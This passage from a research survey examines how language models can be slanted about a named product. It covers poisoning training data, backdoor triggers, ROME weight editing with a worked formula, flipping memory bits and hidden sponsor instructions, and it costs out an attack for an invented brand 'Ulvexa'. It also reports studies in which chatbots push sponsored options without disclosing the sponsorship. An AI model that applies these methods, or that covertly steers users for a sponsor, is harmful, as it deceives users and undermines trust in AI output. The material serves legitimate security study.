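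This turns model spinning into data poisoning. It also avoids the circularity noted earlier, because spinning supplies the slanted model that writes the examples. However, the poisoned examples made up 28% of the mixture, and all of them were about articles that mentioned Bolsheviks, so anyone who looked through the data would have a good chance of noticing the pattern.

### Larger models and other sources of slant

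BART is tiny by current standards. BLOOM, an open model from 2022, has more than a thousand times as many weights. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov guessed that spinning would work even better on larger models, but it worked slightly less well on a larger version of BART. That version, with 406 million weights, reached 61.0% positive summaries, against about 65% for the smaller one. In their first paper, the larger version had reached only 51%. Training for longer also weakened the effect. After 300,000 steps, the smaller model's summaries were more accurate, but only 49% of those with the name were positive.

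Later experiments on larger models mostly replaced the classifier with another source of slant. One reason is that slanted text became easy to get. In *Backdooring Instruction-Tuned Large Language Models with Virtual Prompt Injection*, Yan, Yadav and colleagues (2023) had an OpenAI model answer questions about a topic, with an added instruction to make the sentiment subtly more negative. They then deleted the instruction and trained Alpaca, a chat model with 7 billion weights, on the questions and answers. Alpaca learned to respond as if the instruction were still there. Its share of negative answers rose from 0% to 44.5% for Joe Biden, from 6% to 72% for OpenAI and from 10% to 32% for abortion.

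Yan, Yadav and colleagues suspect that OpenAI was the easiest target because it was a fairly new subject in 2023, so the new attitude had less existing text to override than it did for abortion, which people have argued about for decades. If they are right, new products would also be easier to target. But this is a guess based on three topics that differ in many other ways, and the fifteen names above show no such pattern. A chatbot judged the sentiment of the answers. Another model rated the quality of the Biden answers at 5.3 out of 10, down from 7.3, yet when the researchers read the answers themselves, they found the bias hard to identify without consulting outside sources.

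An attacker who controls the training doesn't need a second model to write the slanted text. *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models* (Das, Chantasantitam and colleagues, 2026) studied a dishonest model builder, using the same three topics and the 7-billion-weight version of Llama 2. In some tests, Llama 2 itself wrote the slanted training answers. GPT-5-nano scored the models' answers for negativity from 0 to 1. The original model scored 0.13 on every topic. After fine-tuning on only its own negative answers, it scored 0.58 on OpenAI, 0.44 on Biden and 0.24 on abortion. When these answers made up 5% of the training material, the scores stayed close to 0.13. The same share of answers written by GPT-4 raised the scores to 0.51, 0.45 and 0.25.

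Training for a positive slant mostly failed. The best result in these tests was 0.10, barely below where the model started. Das and colleagues think this is partly because Llama 2 was already so positive that it had little room to become more so. They also found that the original model assigned higher probability to the negative training answers than to the positive ones, which would make the negative answers easier to learn. In the BART experiments, where most summaries started out negative, positive spin moved them further than negative spin did. The direction that works therefore seems to depend a lot on the model's usual tone. Chatbots tend to describe products favorably, so the seller of Ulvexa might gain more by training a model to disparage a competitor than by training it to praise Ulvexa.

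How often the bias appears depends heavily, and somewhat unpredictably, on the choice of trigger. In *BackdoorLLM*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned four chat models with 7 to 13 billion weights to express a chosen sentiment when a trigger was present. This worked between 5% and 92% of the time, depending on the trigger and the model. When the trigger was a topic of discussion, the type closest to a product name, the rate was 14% for the smaller Llama 2 and 82% for the larger one. The researchers suspect that the weakest triggers, numbers such as "2024", have too little meaning for a model to connect them with an attitude. If that is right, an odd but distinctive name like Ulvexa should work better than a number.

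According to *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026), a model can pick up another model's bias by training on its answers to unrelated questions, most reliably when both models derive from the same original model.

Another approach also uses a second model to grade the output, but it needs no pseudo-words. Many developers train a reward model, which learns from human choices to score answers. The language model writes several answers to each question, the reward model picks the best, and the language model trains on it. Because the reward model scores finished text, no gradient has to pass through the choice of words. In *Best-of-Venom*, Baumgärtner, Gao and colleagues (2024) added slanted examples to the data for both models to make an 11-billion-weight model mention names such as Coca-Cola, Pfizer or Shell in a positive or negative light. By their criteria,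 18 of 24 attempts succeeded. In ten of the twelve attempts at positive slant, the model ended up mentioning the name favourably in at least 95% of its answers, even where it was irrelevant, which users would notice quickly. Here too a language model judged the sentiment, but the researchers checked 480 of its verdicts by hand and found 90.2% of them correct.

This method did need slanted text, which another language model wrote. Baumgärtner and colleagues also estimated that an attacker who could influence only the reward model would probably succeed only if the untouched language model already mentioned the name with the desired sentiment in more than about 5% of its answers. This is because a reward model can only select from the answers it gets. No untouched model would mention Ulvexa at all. Model spinning avoids this problem because the user's text already contains the name.

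## Experiments that change a finished model or its instructions

Training a slant into a model requires a set of examples and control over the training. Someone who has a finished model needs neither. They can edit the weights to insert one false claim about a name, flip a few of their stored bits, or leave the weights alone and put an instruction before the user's question.

### Writing one fact into the weights

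Knowledge editing began as a way to correct one of a model's answers without changing the others. Retraining a whole model is wasteful when only one answer needs correcting, such as the name of a country's president after an election. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) introduced a widely used method called Rank-One Model Editing (ROME).

They first worked out where GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion weights, stores facts such as the Space Needle being in Seattle. They scrambled the activations for the name, then restored the original activations one place at a time. Over 1,000 statements, scrambling lowered the probability of the original answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring the activations only at the last token of the name in layer 15 brought back 8.7 of those points.

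Most of this effect came from a part of the layer called the multilayer perceptron (MLP). Meng and colleagues treat one of its weight matrices, W, as a store of keys and values. The key is a list of numbers that the MLP computes from the text. At the end of a name, the key roughly identifies that name. Multiplying W by the key gives the value, another list of numbers, which carries what the model has learned about the name to later layers.

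ROME changes W so that one key returns a new value, while disturbing the values for other keys as little as possible:

Ŵ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k)ᵀ, with Λ = (v − Wk) / ((C⁻¹k)ᵀk)

Suppose the seller wants a model to believe that Ulvexa comes from Switzerland.

| Term | Meaning | For the Ulvexa claim |
|---|---|---|
| k | The key for the name | The average key at the end of "Ulvexa", over about 50 short random texts that end with the name |
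| v | The value that W should return | A value that makes "Switzerland" likely after "Ulvexa comes from" but barely changes what follows "Ulvexa is a" |
| Wk | The value that W returns now | Whatever the model currently associates with the name |
| C | How heavily ordinary text uses each part of the key | An estimate from Wikipedia text, the same for every edit |
| Λ | The gap between v and Wk, rescaled | The amount that makes the new matrix return exactly v |
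| Ŵ | The edited matrix | The replacement for W in the model |

A toy case shows what C does. Let a key have two numbers and a value only one, and suppose that a value of 11 makes the model say "Switzerland". Let W = (1, 0) and let Ulvexa's key be (1, 1), so that W returns 1 and the gap is 10. Ordinary text uses the first part of the key heavily and the second part rarely, so C has 9 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Then C⁻¹k = (1/9, 1), Λ = 10 ÷ (10/9) = 9, and

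Ŵ = (1, 0) + 9 × (1/9, 1) = (2, 9)

The new matrix returns 2 + 9 = 11 for Ulvexa. For another name, with the key (1, 0), the result rises from 1 to 2. C puts most of the change where it has little effect on other names. Without C, the same edit would have added (5, 5) to W and raised the other name's result from 1 to 6.

The edit requires only one statement and no existing text about the name. In a test on 10,000 facts, editing raised the share of statements that GPT-2 XL completed as intended from 22.2% to 99.8%. This doesn't show that the method works equally well for a name the model has never seen. The model would compute a key for "Ulvexa", as it does for any text, but that key might be hard to distinguish from the keys for similar-looking names. The edit also supplies only one fact, so a model edited to place Ulvexa in Switzerland could still describe it as a weedkiller.

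### How far an edited fact spreads

For *EditRisk-Bench*, Mao, Lin and colleagues (2026) inserted false, biased and harmful statements into several models and tested what else changed. The table gives their results for false facts in Llama 3 8B. MEMIT, a successor to ROME, edits many facts at once. IKE places the false fact and some examples in the prompt, and WISE keeps new facts in a separate memory.

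| Method | Gives the false answer | Gives it on related questions | Keeps unrelated answers | Gets multi-step questions "right" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 22.0% | 22.1% | – | 13% to 16% |
| ROME | 99.1% | 58.4% | 41.7% | 21.0% |
| MEMIT | 72.1% | 38.7% | 36.8% | 16.1% |
| IKE | 60.3% | 51.5% | 64.1% | 30.1% |
| WISE | 100% | 98.6% | 100% | 47.9% |

The last column scores a separate set of questions that require combining facts, such as who governs the country that Ulvexa comes from. An answer counts as "right" if it follows from the false fact. ROME made the model repeat every edited fact in this set but raised the score on the combined questions by only about five points, so the model mostly didn't reason from the edited facts. A parent who asks whether Ulvexa is safe for a child would probably get much the same answer after the Swiss edit as before. To change that answer, the seller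 would have to edit the safety claim itself.

Inserting five false facts with ROME barely affected Llama 3 8B's general ability, lowering its scores on two tests of general knowledge and two of reasoning by at most 1.3 points. Mao and colleagues conclude that such edits are hard to notice. But ROME also changed more than half of the unrelated answers in the table, which a tester who asked about other facts might well spot. Xie, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing the Deceptiveness of Knowledge Editing*, used different questions on the same model and found that ROME preserved 83% to 85% of unrelated answers, so the damage depends a lot on the questions. It also grows with the number of edits. *Lifelong Knowledge Editing requires Better Regularization* (2025) reports that earlier work had shown models deteriorating under a long series of ROME or MEMIT edits, though a seller with one product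 needs only a few.

In the benchmark, commonsense claims were inserted successfully more often than obscure ones, and they carried over better to related questions. *Position* (Youssef, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) gives examples of both kinds from earlier work. "Boiled garlic water cures COVID-19" is a commonsense claim, and "Osteoblasts impede myelination" is an obscure one. Mao and colleagues suggest that a claim is easier to insert if it fits what the model already knows. This counts against the idea that an unknown name is always the easiest target. But a claim about bone cells differs from one about a new brand, because a model that has never read about Ulvexa has nothing for the claim to conflict with.

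Editing a model can also shift the attitudes it expresses. Youssef and colleagues describe an experiment by Chen and colleagues in which inserting one gender-biased sentence made Llama 3 more biased in most other categories too, such as race and religion. Such a spread would be a drawback for an attacker who wants to disparage a single competitor, because it makes the tampering easier to notice.

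### Who can edit a model, and how long the edit lasts

Anyone who can download a model can edit it. According to Youssef and colleagues, free software automates most of the process, and inserting ten facts into a 7-billion-weight Llama model with MEMIT takes less than three minutes. Getting other people to use the edited model is harder. Sites such as Hugging Face let users upload altered copies of popular models, and nobody verifies that uploaders have disclosed all their changes. An operator can edit its own model directly.

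Further training can weaken an edit, as it did with model spinning. Cheng, Youssef and colleagues (2025), in *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Edits?*, tested this in 254 configurations, and the results varied widely. After 1,000 edits to Llama 2 with a method called AlphaEdit, a light form of fine-tuning on unrelated questions cut the success rate from 93.2% to 50.5%. After 100 MEMIT edits to GPT-J, an older model, retraining all the weights lowered the rate only from 99.1% to 98.0%. An attacker who doesn't know what the victim will do with the model can't count on either outcome. Cheng and colleagues did not test ROME, but *Retention analysis of edited knowledge after fine-tuning* (2025) reports that facts inserted with ROME or MEMIT survived further training less well than facts the model had learned in the ordinary way.

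An edit that replaces an old fact can also fail without any further training. Xie and colleagues changed facts in Llama 3 8B and then put text about the old answer before the question. After a ROME edit, the model went back to the old answer in 38% to 62% of cases, depending on the kind of text. They selected cases that showed this problem, so the rate for ordinary questions is presumably lower. An invented fact about Ulvexa doesn't have this weakness because there is no old answer.

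An edit to a model's weights does not carry over to a different model, or to a new version that the developer trained from a clean copy. The attacker would have to edit the new weights and get them into use again.

### Twelve flipped bits

Yan and colleagues, who made a model favour Coca-Cola over Pepsi by flipping bits, changed an opinion rather than a fact. Their method, CogBias, searches for a small set of bits that most increases the score

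d = Φ(y, Coca-Cola) − Φ(y, Pepsi)

where y is the model's answer and Φ is a classifier's rating, from −1 to 1, of how favourably the answer treats each brand. If a question concerns only one brand, only that brand's rating counts. The classifier gives more weight to words near the brand's name, whereas the one in the BART experiments rated the whole summary.

CogBias's objective rewards a higher d and penalises four side effects: ratings that vary from one answer to the next, changed answers to unrelated questions, ratings that depend on how the user words the question, and large changes to the weights.

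The table compares the results for Llama 3.2 3B, a model with about 3 billion weights.

| Change to the model | Biased training examples | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 12.5% |
| 12 random bits | 0 | 19.3% |
| 28 bits, chosen only to raise d | 0 | 83.2% |
| 12 bits, chosen with the full objective | 0 | 85.0% |
| Fine-tuning of 2.3 million weights | 300 pairs | 89.6% |

An answer counted as a success if its score moved by more than 0.2 in the intended direction. This threshold is low, and the untouched model met it 12.5% of the time because its answers vary between runs. The average shifts were much larger, at +0.58 for Coca-Cola and −0.61 for Pepsi. Before the attack, the model said that both companies had environmental initiatives. Afterwards it praised Coca-Cola's packaging and falsely said that Pepsi had adopted no such strategies. The ratings of 14 other brands moved by only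 0.021 on average.

The attack was less effective on the two larger models, with a success rate of 71.8% on Mistral 7B and 62.8% on a Qwen model with 14 billion weights. Size may not explain the trend, since the three models come from different companies. Yan and colleagues also offer a proof that only a few bits matter, but it assumes that only a few weights affect the score.

The zeros in the table need qualification because the attack did use opinionated text about the two brands, though not to train the language model. The search used 200 questions about the brands, and the researchers had fine-tuned the classifier on texts they collected about Coca-Cola and Pepsi. For Ulvexa, the seller would have to write such texts or make do with a general-purpose classifier. Flipping bits might also be harder for a new name than for these two famous brands, because the model has no existing bias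 for or against it that a few flipped bits could amplify.

Yan and colleagues also did not demonstrate the physical attack, which uses Rowhammer to flip bits in memory. They ran their experiments in ordinary machine-learning software on one isolated server. They cite other researchers' attacks on phones and shared servers as evidence that such flips are feasible. A real attacker would need all twelve chosen bits to be in memory cells vulnerable to Rowhammer.

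Only someone who can disturb the memory of the machine running the model could carry out this attack. The effect would probably be short-lived, because restarting the program reloads the clean weights from disk. A new version of the model has different weights, so the attacker would need to repeat both the search and the flips. A supplier could make the twelve changes last by saving them in the model file, but it could also fine-tune the model, which worked slightly better.

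### Instructions the user does not see

An operator can get a similar result by writing a sentence in the system prompt. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, set up 23 models as assistants on a flight-booking site, told them that some airlines were sponsors, and encouraged them to favour the sponsors without ordering them to. When a user asked for a flight, the models could recommend a sponsored one or another at roughly half the price. Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the sponsored flight more than half the time. The rate was 83% for Grok 4.1 Fast, 50% for GPT-5.1, 37% for Gemini 3 Pro and 28% for Claude 4.5 Opus.

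The researchers picked the sponsoring airlines at random for each trial, so the preference must have come from the instruction and not from anything the models had read about the airlines. The models rarely lied about the flights, but they often left out information. In a related test, Claude 4.5 Opus failed to disclose the sponsorship in 98% of the cases where it mentioned a sponsored flight, and GPT-5.1 in 89%. Recommendations also varied with the customer's apparent wealth, with Gemini 3 Pro recommending the more expensive flight to 74% of users who seemed well off and 27% of those who seemed poor.

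*Just Ask for a Table* (Maier, Sopa and colleagues, 2026) repeated the flight test on ten open models and two older OpenAI models. The open models recommended the sponsored flight 46.9% of the time on average, ranging from 17% to 81%. An early version of the test gave a rate of only 4.7% because the model judging the answers ran out of space before reaching a verdict, so these percentages depend a good deal on how the answers are scored. When users first asked for a neutral comparison table, the average fell to 1.0%. The table helped because the model had the price of the cheaper flight and only needed to show it. A table about Ulvexa would contain whatever the operator had told the model about it.

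Hidden instructions can add false facts as well as preferences. IKE puts the false fact in the prompt, so it works on closed models, whose weights outsiders can't edit. Mao and colleagues found that GPT-4 repeated 93% of facts inserted this way but gave the answer that followed from them on only 29% of multi-step questions. PokeMQA, which splits a question into steps, raised this to 69%. Someone who controls the whole application, not just one sentence of the prompt, can therefore get a model to reason from a false claim much more reliably than with ROME.

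The strongest evidence about effects on people also comes from an experiment with hidden instructions. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) had 2,012 regular readers use either a search page or a chatbot to choose an e-book to keep. They randomly designated a fifth of the books as "sponsored".

| What the participant used | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
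|---|---|---|
| Search page with sponsored books near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot that listed sponsored books first | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade and hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

The detection score is the share of the books a participant named as promoted that were actually sponsored. Participants who noticed no bias scored zero. Placing a book first had little effect, but talking it up nearly tripled its share of choices compared with the search page. The labels had no statistically significant effect on what people chose. Hiding the intent made the chatbot less persuasive, so an operator gives up some influence for secrecy. Steered participants were about as willing as the others to keep their book rather than take a dollar. When Salvi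 and colleagues revealed the sponsorship, the share who kept it fell by only about five percentage points. A free e-book is a low-stakes choice, and people may be more careful when choosing a supplement for their child.

An operator can promote a political view in the same way. *Unknown Unknowns* (2026) describes a 2023 study by Jakesch and colleagues in which a writing assistant set up to favour one viewpoint changed what people wrote and their attitudes afterwards. The extra instruction doesn't make a chatbot noticeably worse at other things either. *Ads that Talk Back* (2024) reports a drop of roughly 2% on certain benchmarks when a model also had to serve advertisements.

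This route is open to the operator, to an employee who can change the system prompt, and to any business that builds its own chatbot on someone else's model. It requires neither access to the weights nor machine-learning skill. Unlike the other two routes, it lasts when the developer fine-tunes or replaces the weights, because the instruction is stored outside the model. Its effect can still change with each version of the model. GPT-4o recommended the sponsored flight 45% of the time in the tests by Maier and colleagues, while the results of Wu, Liu and colleagues imply about 71%. Maier and colleagues think the most likely reason is that OpenAI updated the model between the two sets of tests.

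## Poisoning experiments and what they require by comparison

A hidden instruction takes effect immediately, but only someone with access to the chatbot's prompt can write it. Outsiders can still influence a model through the text it trains on. In 2021, Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov's first objection to this method was that writing slanted text about a new name takes work. Researchers have since found that a small amount of text is often enough to poison a model.

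### One-sided text that already exists

Training on one-sided writing works well when there is plenty of it. *Truth, Lies and Automation*, a 2021 report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, describes tests of OpenAI's GPT-3 as a writer of disinformation. GPT-3 could turn a headline into a story that fitted a chosen worldview, and fine-tuning made its performance consistent. Breaking Defense, a military news site, reported that one of the researchers, Andrew Lohn, said a fairly small dataset and half an hour of training had turned GPT into "a New York Times writer". But Ulvexa has no archive to train on, unlike the New York Times, which has an enormous one. Fine-tuning of this kind would also change the tone of everything the model writes, not only what it writes about one name.

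Corpus bias can have a similar effect without anyone choosing the training text for its slant. The Chinese government scripts some of the country's newspaper articles. *State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports that about 3.1 million documents in the Chinese part of CulturaX, a public training dataset, share long passages with these articles or with articles from a government-approved study app. They make up 1.64% of the Chinese documents, and there are about 41 times as many of them as there are documents from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mention political leaders and institutions, the share ranged from 3% to 24%. Only 12% of the matching documents came from a known government or news site, so excluding those sites would still leave most of them in the training data.

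To test what such text does to a model, Waight and colleagues trained Llama 2 further on scripted articles, then gave it ordinary fine-tuning in English. After only 6,400 articles, almost 80% of its answers to questions in Chinese were more favourable to China's government than the original model's. Asked whether China is an autocracy, the original model answered yes, while the retrained one answered no and referred to the "people's democracy". State-controlled media's unscripted articles about the same events had a weaker effect, so the scripts' wording seems to matter as well as their subject. Llama 2's earlier training data had included relatively little Chinese text, which may have made the model easier to influence.

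Waight and colleagues also found that GPT-3.5 answered questions about China more favourably in Chinese than in English. Across 37 countries, commercial models gave more favourable answers about governments with more control over the media when asked in the country's own language. These comparisons can't prove that state media caused the difference, and Waight and colleagues say no single piece of their evidence is decisive. They believe the influence has been unintentional so far, which makes it corpus bias. If a government published the same articles to reach language models, that would be data poisoning.

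Researchers disagree about how much of a model's slant comes from pre-training. Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025), in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, found that open training datasets lean left and that the models' stances correlate strongly with those in the data, in most cases even before fine-tuning. But in *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025), three models were near the American political centre before fine-tuning and close to strong Democrats after it. The researchers used different measures, so the results don't necessarily conflict. The second result suggests that fine-tuning may overwrite a slant that a model picked up from the web, including one introduced by a poisoner.

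### Poison that doesn't mention the name

If an attacker adds slanted examples to a training set, someone may find them by searching for the name. Wallace, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *Concealed Data Poisoning Attacks on NLP Models*, showed that the examples don't have to contain the name. They wanted a sentiment classifier to rate any sentence about the film "James Bond: No Time to Die" as positive. They started with negative sentences about the film, labelled them positive, and had a program replace the words one at a time.

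The program chose each replacement by simulating a step of the victim's training:

θ′ = θ − η∇L(D + p; θ)

where θ and θ′ are the weights before and after the step, D stands for the ordinary training examples, p for the poison example, ∇L for the gradient of the training loss and η for the size of the step. The program then estimated which change to p would make a model with the weights θ′ misjudge more sentences about the film. It continued until none of the tokens in the film's title were left. One result contained the phrase "j youth delicious; a stagger to extent lacks focus".

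Fifty of these examples, in a training set of 67,439, made the classifier rate 49% of negative sentences about the film as positive. With 50 examples that did name the film, the figure was 100%. In both cases, accuracy on other sentences fell by no more than 0.1 percentage points. The program used several substitute models, so the attacker didn't need the victim's weights, but the substitutes had the same design as the victim's model.

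Wallace and colleagues also tried to make a small language model write negative text after the words "Apple iPhone", which is closer to what a competitor of Ulvexa would want. They fine-tuned it on about 50,000 Reddit comments plus the poison examples. Poison examples that named the iPhone had no effect when there were fewer than 50. With 150 examples that didn't name it, human readers judged nearly 20% of the model's outputs to be negative. Some of these examples were complaints about phones from "George Billboard" or about the "Microsoft iPad".

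The method hides the slanted text, but someone still has to write it. The researchers began with 100 hostile statements about the iPhone. The method may also depend on the model already associating the target with similar names. "Microsoft iPad" is clearly similar to "Apple iPhone", but an invented name like Ulvexa might have no similar names, and Wallace and colleagues didn't test one.

### How many documents a backdoor takes

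Souly and colleagues used 250 simple poisoned documents to make models write gibberish after a trigger. Each document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, then the trigger, then 400 to 900 random tokens. The researchers trained 72 models, including some with half or double the usual amount of clean text.

The result contradicted earlier researchers' common assumption that an attacker needs a fixed share of the training data, which would make large models very hard to poison. If the attacker instead needs a fixed number of documents, a bigger training set doesn't require more of them and offers more places to put them.

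Two further tests gave similar results. In one, a trigger made a model with 6.9 billion weights switch from English to German, and the attack's success depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had seen. In the other, Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to obey harmful requests that contained a trigger. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 had little effect on the attack's success.

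Producing gibberish or German is easier to learn than an opinion about a name, because the model has to do roughly the same thing every time. To praise Ulvexa, it would have to say different things in answer to different questions. Souly and colleagues leave open whether more complex behaviour requires more poisoned documents. They cite an experiment closer to teaching an opinion, in which Wan and colleagues used 100 poisoned fine-tuning examples to make an older model, T5, treat arbitrary words as negative.

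Souly and colleagues also didn't test whether the backdoors from pre-training would survive the fine-tuning that turns a model into a chatbot. Further pre-training on clean text gradually weakened the language-switching backdoor.

### Preferences between two brands

Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, planted opinions about three pairs of competitors: Citroën and Renault, Boeing and Airbus, and Pfizer and Moderna. For each pair, they wrote 60 short questions with answers that favoured the first company, for example by saying that Citroën cars are more comfortable. They kept 20 of these for testing and mixed the other 40 into the pre-training text, repeating them until they made up 0.001%, 0.01% or 0.1% of the training tokens.

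The test gave each model two answers that were identical except that the companies' names were swapped. The score is how often the model gave a higher probability to the answer that favoured the attacker's choice. Without poison, the models scored between 51% and 57%. The table shows how many percentage points the poison added, averaged over the three pairs.

| Weights in the model | Before fine-tuning: 0.001% poison | 0.01% | 0.1% | After fine-tuning: 0.001% poison | 0.01% | 0.1% |
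|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | +3.0 | +9.5 | +18.6 | +1.8 | +5.5 | +7.4 |
| 150 million | +4.7 | +16.0 | +20.1 | +3.1 | +5.3 | +5.6 |
| 260 million | +6.5 | +15.1 | +19.6 | +4.2 | +2.9 | +4.9 |
| 709 million | +11.1 | +17.6 | +20.7 | +1.5 | +2.7 | +0.9 |
| 1.3 billion | +11.2 | +18.7 | +19.0 | +2.3 | +3.3 | +2.6 |

Before fine-tuning, the poison clearly worked, even at the lowest rate. Fine-tuning on clean chat and safety examples then removed most of the effect, especially in the larger models. About three points remained in the largest model, which could be noise because there were only 20 test questions for each pair. The table covers poison written as a dialogue between a user and an assistant, which a developer could easily filter out. When Graf and colleagues left out the speaker labels, so that the text looked more like an ordinary comment, the largest model was 0.3 points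 below the clean model after fine-tuning.

This is a problem for an attacker who wants to reach chatbot users, though the largest model tested is tiny by current standards and nobody knows whether the trend continues in larger ones. The test also compares only probabilities, so it doesn't show how often a model would recommend Citroën to someone asking which car to buy.

Graf and colleagues varied the poison's share of the training text, but their results fit the idea that the amount of poison matters more than its share. Each model trained on about 40 tokens per weight, so the model with 709 million weights trained on about 284,000 poisoned tokens at the 0.001% rate, and the one with 65 million trained on about 260,000 at the 0.01% rate. Their scores before fine-tuning rose by similar amounts, 11.1 and 9.5 points, even though the poison's share differed by a factor of ten.

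### Getting comments into the training text

The text could reach a training set through public comment sections, where the attacker doesn't need to own the website. Graf and colleagues estimated the chance of this for a random web page by multiplying three numbers. They found comment sections on 3.4% of pages in a recent release of Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages that many developers use. When they replaced existing comments in the archived pages with poison, 71.9% of it survived the conversion of the page to plain text. Of the pages that still contained it, 5.5% passed the filters for language and quality used for an open model, Olmo 3. So the chance is

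0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013

or about 0.13%. To get 250 poisoned pages into the training text, an attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages, most of which would turn out not to have a comment section. Graf and colleagues consider this feasible with software that posts comments automatically.

However, the figure of 250 comes from the gibberish experiments, where documents averaged 1,680 tokens, whereas the comments averaged 37.5 words. At the lowest poison rate, the largest model in the brand experiments was trained on about 520,000 poisoned tokens, or roughly 10,000 comments of that length. By the same arithmetic, the attacker would have to try nearly eight million pages and post on about 260,000 of them, for an effect that mostly disappeared after fine-tuning. Writing longer comments or choosing sites that the filters tend to keep would reduce these numbers.

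The attacker's real odds could be worse, because Graf and colleagues posted nothing on live websites, where spam protection might block many of the comments. Other developers' filters may be stricter or looser than the ones in the study. Buying ads instead would not work, because the text of automated ads doesn't appear in the plain text that crawlers keep.

Some developers have a language model rewrite web pages before training on them. In one test, rewriting removed the poison meant to make the trained model produce gibberish but preserved about two-thirds of the false or slanted claims. A claim that one brand is better than another looks like ordinary content, so the rewriting model tends to keep it.

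### A few examples in the fine-tuning data

Poison in the fine-tuning data acts later, when less training remains to weaken its effect, and the datasets are much smaller, but the poison is harder to insert. In *Cascading Adversarial Bias from Injection to Distillation in Language Models*, Chaudhari, Hayes and colleagues (2025) assume that the attacker pays some of the contractors who write example answers for a developer. They consider this realistic because thousands of people may contribute remotely with little supervision, and because a contractor can defend a subtly biased answer as a matter of style.

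Chaudhari and colleagues also tested whether the bias passes to other models. Developers often train a small "student" model on the answers of a larger "teacher", a process called distillation, because small models are cheaper to run. The researchers put 25 poisoned examples into the teacher's fine-tuning data, 0.25% of the total. On the task that the attacker had targeted, 69.4% of the teacher's answers and 76.9% of the student's were biased, although the attacker had no access to the student's training. When the attacker aimed to bias all tasks, the student showed the bias roughly 6 to 29 times as often as the teacher on tasks outside the training data.

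In one example, a customer complains that a product's thin glass broke and cut their feet. The student's summary of the review suggests looking for alternatives on "Gibble Shopping". Gibble appears to be an invented name. If so, poisoning can make a model promote a brand that was absent from its training data before the poisoning, which Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov thought would be difficult.

But here the task triggered the advertisement, and the review didn't mention Gibble. The seller of Ulvexa might use the same approach to make a model recommend Ulvexa when it summarizes reviews of other supplements. This wouldn't necessarily change the model's answer to a parent who already knows the name and asks whether the product is safe.

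Sun, Suri and colleagues (2026), in *PoisonForge*, needed even fewer examples. They fine-tuned 12 open models with 2 to 32 billion weights on 1,000 ordinary examples and 10 poisoned ones, to make the models mention a chosen year, animal, place or person in poems and stories. For 11 of the 12 models, at least one version of the attack succeeded more than 70% of the time, but the average over all versions was 38.8%. Larger models were not consistently harder to poison. The chosen word almost never appeared in other tasks, and the models' scores on standard tests of ability changed by about one percentage point on average.

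An attempt counted as a success if the chosen word appeared in the text, so a poem that insulted Guatemala counted as much as one that praised it. The highest success rate, 91.5%, was for mentioning years, which probably fit into a story more easily than the name of a supplement. The success rate fell from 34% for 100-word outputs to 12% for 1,000-word outputs. Using the word five times in each poisoned example instead of once roughly doubled the success rate.

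### Whether the shortage of text still matters

The amounts of writing in these experiments are small.

| Aim of the poison | Text the attacker needed | Who or what wrote it |
|---|---|---|
| Negative text after "Apple iPhone" | 100 hostile statements as a starting point | The researchers, before a program removed the name |
| Gibberish after a trigger | 250 documents, about 420,000 tokens in all | A program that added random tokens to ordinary text |
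| A preference for one company over another | 40 questions with answers, about 1,500 words, repeated many times | The researchers |
| Mentions of a chosen word in poems and stories | 10 examples, about 3,000 tokens in all | GPT-4o, with a second model rating how natural they sounded |

One person could write 1,500 words about Ulvexa in an afternoon. Larger amounts of text were already cheap to produce when Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov made their argument. In *Disinformation at Scale*, Lohn and Musser (2021) estimated that GPT-3 could write about 90,000 words in 1.75 hours on hardware that cost $50 an hour. At that price, 250 documents as long as the ones in the gibberish experiments would have cost about $300. Few people had access to GPT-3 at the time, but anyone can now use a better model.

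Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov's second objection, that automatic writing would be circular, assumes that the attacker has no other model that will write slanted text when told to. In Lohn and Musser's example, GPT-3 rewrote a news story about the storming of the US Capitol. The original headline said that Donald Trump had not asked his supporters to disperse, and the new one called him "Rightfully Disappointed". A poisoner could have produced flattering summaries in much the same way to slant a summarising model. CSET judged that GPT-3 did such rewriting reasonably well with little human help, though the test was small. Researchers later used OpenAI's models to write slanted answers for training other chatbots, and Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov themselves used a spun model to write poisoned examples.

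So a lack of existing text no longer seems to be a serious obstacle to poisoning a new name. It may even help, because nothing else in the training data contradicts the poison. The evidence is indirect, because Graf and colleagues used six well-known companies, though their clean models had almost no preference between them. Nobody in these experiments poisoned pre-training text with an invented name and then asked a finished chatbot for its opinion of that name.

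### Access, delay and traces

None of these experiments compared model spinning and poisoning under the same conditions, so any ranking of the two is an inference from separate results with different measures of success.

The biggest difference is probably access to training. An attacker who spins a model controls the loss, can check the result and can start again if it fails. A contractor controls a few examples and can't ensure that the developer keeps them. Someone who posts comments doesn't know which pages a developer will collect. The results suggest that access matters more than the amount of text. Ten or 25 examples in the fine-tuning data often had a large effect, while the equivalent of 10,000 comments in the pre-training data had only a small effect after fine-tuning. The seller of Ulvexa might therefore get more from one dishonest contractor than from a very large comment campaign.

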